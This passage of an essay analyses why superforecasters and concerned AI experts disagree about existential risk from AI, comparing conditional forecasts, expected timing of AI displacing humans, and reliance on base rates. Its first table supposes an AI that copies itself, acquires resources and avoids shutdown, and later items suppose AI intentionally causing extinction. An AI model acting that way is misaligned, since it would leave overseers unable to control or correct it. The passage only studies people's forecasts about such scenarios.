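The direction of the changes is more revealing than their average size. These are the groups' median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if various events occurred by 2030. Their initial medians were 0.1% and 25%.

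| Event by 2030 | Skeptics, if it happens | Concerned, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group confirms a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 0.1% | 6% |
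| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives AI extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 1% | 28% |

(Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

The theoretical solution provides the clearest comparison because both groups gave it a 5% chance. It would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than 90% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. But a demonstration would move the median skeptic, whose estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. This is a fairly good sign that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence, and it matches what the skeptics wrote about theory.

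The same preference appears in how much participants thought they could learn from other people changing their minds. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic. A change of mind among alignment researchers was worth nothing to them. For the median concerned participant, a change of mind among alignment researchers was worth 2.43%, and one among superforecasters 0.43%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of good new evidence, and weren't planning simply to copy their peers. Gus, a skeptic, said of the alignment researchers that they "seem to think very differently to me."

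The comparison is somewhat unfair because one question was about superforecasters becoming more worried, while the other was about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A skeptic who thinks the researchers worry too much will already expect them to calm down eventually, and so has little reason to react when they do. Nobody asked the skeptics what they would think if the researchers became more worried. A better test would be to ask both groups how they would react to each kind of expert becoming more worried and becoming less worried.

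A skeptic could also ignore a theoretical solution to alignment because of a belief about AI. If they think ordinary testing and regulation will keep AI under control, they already expect no deaths from the problem it solves, so they have no reason to lower their estimate of catastrophe.

Participants may have pictured different events when they read the same question. James, a skeptic, noted that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that finding them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. A concerned participant might imagine an AI that governments had tried and failed to switch off. Within the concerned group, Xander thought the finding would raise the risk by ten percentage points because it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while Zoe would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. Since two people on the same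 side can revise their estimates in opposite directions in response to the same fact, the two sides could also respond differently without using different methods.

The conditional estimates were also unstable. The concerned group's median for the two deadly events was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, so the events were a reason for more concern in the shorter exercise but for slightly less in the longer one. Concerned participants mostly hadn't expected new policies to change their minds much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. These measurements depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and evidently they don't know this very well.

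### A disagreement about speed

The best evidence that the difference is one of belief comes from a survey that looked much further ahead. It asked about a group of severe harms from AI, including human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in the typical person's well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of severe harm from AI | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
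|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over centuries. The skeptics gave severe harm a 30% chance, which they would hardly have done if they simply refused to believe theories about dangerous AI.

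The two groups differed in the same way on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never." The skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so the organizers interviewed some of them to find out why displacement would take so much longer. They said a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought machines would learn physical skills more slowly than mental ones, and that AI might run out of useful training data. These are all claims about AI and the economy that evidence can support or undermine.

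Different expectations about how soon AI will displace humans could explain part of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the concerned group's 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100 comes from a 90% chance that AI displaces humans by then and a 22% risk if it does. A skeptic who accepted the 22% but gave displacement by 2100 only a 5% chance would arrive at 1.1%, which is lower by a factor of 18. That is still about nine times the skeptics' 0.12%, so some other disagreement would have to explain the rest.

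The agreement over a thousand years also comes partly from counting different disasters together. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% for the years before 2100 seems to come from futures in which people survive but are miserable. The skeptics gave a median of 4%, twice the concerned group's, for a future like this caused by human misuse of AI, for example through a state that watches everyone. The concerned group gave 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The long-range questions covered these harms only as a group, so we can't tell whether the two sides would agree about extinction over a thousand years.

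The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, 4.6 times for severe harm by 2100, and 1.3 times for severe harm over a thousand years. Broadening the outcome therefore narrowed the ratio more than lengthening the period did. In percentage points, however, the gap rose from 20 to 27 when the question included more kinds of harm, and fell to 10 only when it covered a thousand years. Speed is clearly an important part of the disagreement, but how much of the disagreement it explains depends on whether the estimates are compared as ratios or in percentage points.

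A belief about how fast AI will spread can also come from a method. The skeptics expected AI to spread slowly partly because earlier technologies had, which is an outside-view argument. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, but those disagreements could also reflect differences in method, because people's forecasts partly depend on which kinds of evidence they trust.

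By 2026, superforecasters and experts had come to expect AGI at about the same time. If disagreement about timing had kept their estimates of catastrophe apart, those estimates should have moved much closer together. If they are still far apart, the groups must disagree mainly about what happens after AGI arrives. It would be easy to test this by comparing the experts' 2026 estimates of catastrophe, which are public, with the superforecasters'.

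### Other explanations of the pattern

Low estimates and the use of base rates could be correlated even if neither causes the other. Selection into each group may have favored both a way of reasoning and an opinion about AI. Within each group, people who constantly cite base rates might give the same estimates as people who never do, and the less worried group would still cite base rates more on average.

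Research on forecasters' written explanations found that superforecasters used comparison classes only slightly more than other people did, which complicates this account. If the same is true of their forecasts about AI, the difference between superforecasters and experts may have little to do with base rates. It might come from what the experts know about AI, or from the people they spend time with.

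#### Knowledge of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe also knew the least about safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The experts' opinions fell into two clusters, with some seeing future AI as a tool that people could always switch off and others seeing it as an agent that would develop its own drives.

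The clusters consist of beliefs about AI, but this does little to support the belief reading, because the survey couldn't have found a cluster of methods. All the statements that Field asked people to rate were about AI or AI safety, and none was about base rates or trust in theory. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. It is also unclear whether learning about safety research makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself, so greater worry didn't go with greater knowledge of every part of AI.

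The 2023 study is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, since eight weeks of examining the case for AI risk hardly changed the skeptics' views. But people may learn something from years of technical work that they can't learn in eight weeks.

#### Friends, motives and temperament

Participants expected to learn most from people like themselves, so a person's estimate may depend heavily on who those people are. This could explain differences in both belief and method, because communities pass on habits of argument along with opinions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study compared academic philosophy with LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Philosophers constantly meet arguments that have plausible premises but convince only their authors, and the commenter had learned from this not to put much faith in argument.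 LessWrong's members also take arguments very seriously, but they have reached agreement on some large questions, which might make them more optimistic about what argument can achieve. The commenter admitted that the forum's members might agree only because they have similar personalities.

The same commenter thought that the two sides had unequal motives, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This has some merit, but superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgment and may not want to sound like people who predict the end of the world. Such motives are easy to suggest for either side, and in 2023 nobody measured them or gave the participants a personality test. Temperament could help explain why people in the 2022 tournament who worried about AI also worried about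 other dangers, but so could a general epistemic style.

#### Choosing the method last

Karger and colleagues suspected that people looked for whatever confirmed their conclusions. If so, a skeptic would endorse reassuring precedents and argue that alarming ones were poor comparisons, while a concerned participant would do the opposite.

Both sides show signs of choosing reference classes to suit their conclusions. Skeptics cited the slow spread of past technologies but rejected the record of species that humans had wiped out. Concerned participants distrusted base rates in general but used that record. However, both sides gave reasons for preferring one comparison to another, and a person who chose reference classes honestly would also accept some and reject others. The clearest evidence against the suspicion is that one concerned participant lowered an estimate after finding the record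 of extinctions milder than expected.

### Has anyone scored individuals?

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 study scored each person's reliance on base rates to compare it with their estimate of AI risk. Other researchers have measured one of the two. The study of written explanations scored individual forecasters' use of comparison classes but compared the scores with accuracy on mostly political questions. Field asked individuals for their opinions about AI but not how they had reached them. Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises of people's arguments, but not in a way that showed which ones served as base rates.

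To separate method from belief, researchers should score how people reason about unrelated subjects before asking them about AI, so that nobody could have chosen a method to suit their conclusion about AI. Some of these subjects should be ones where precedent is alarming but theory is reassuring, to distinguish a preference for precedent from a preference for reassuring conclusions.

Such a study would need more people than took part in 2023. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, roughly the strength of the link between comparison classes and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The 88 superforecasters who answered the tournament's AI questions would be just enough. With only 30 or so AI experts, the study could easily miss a correlation below about 0.5 among them.
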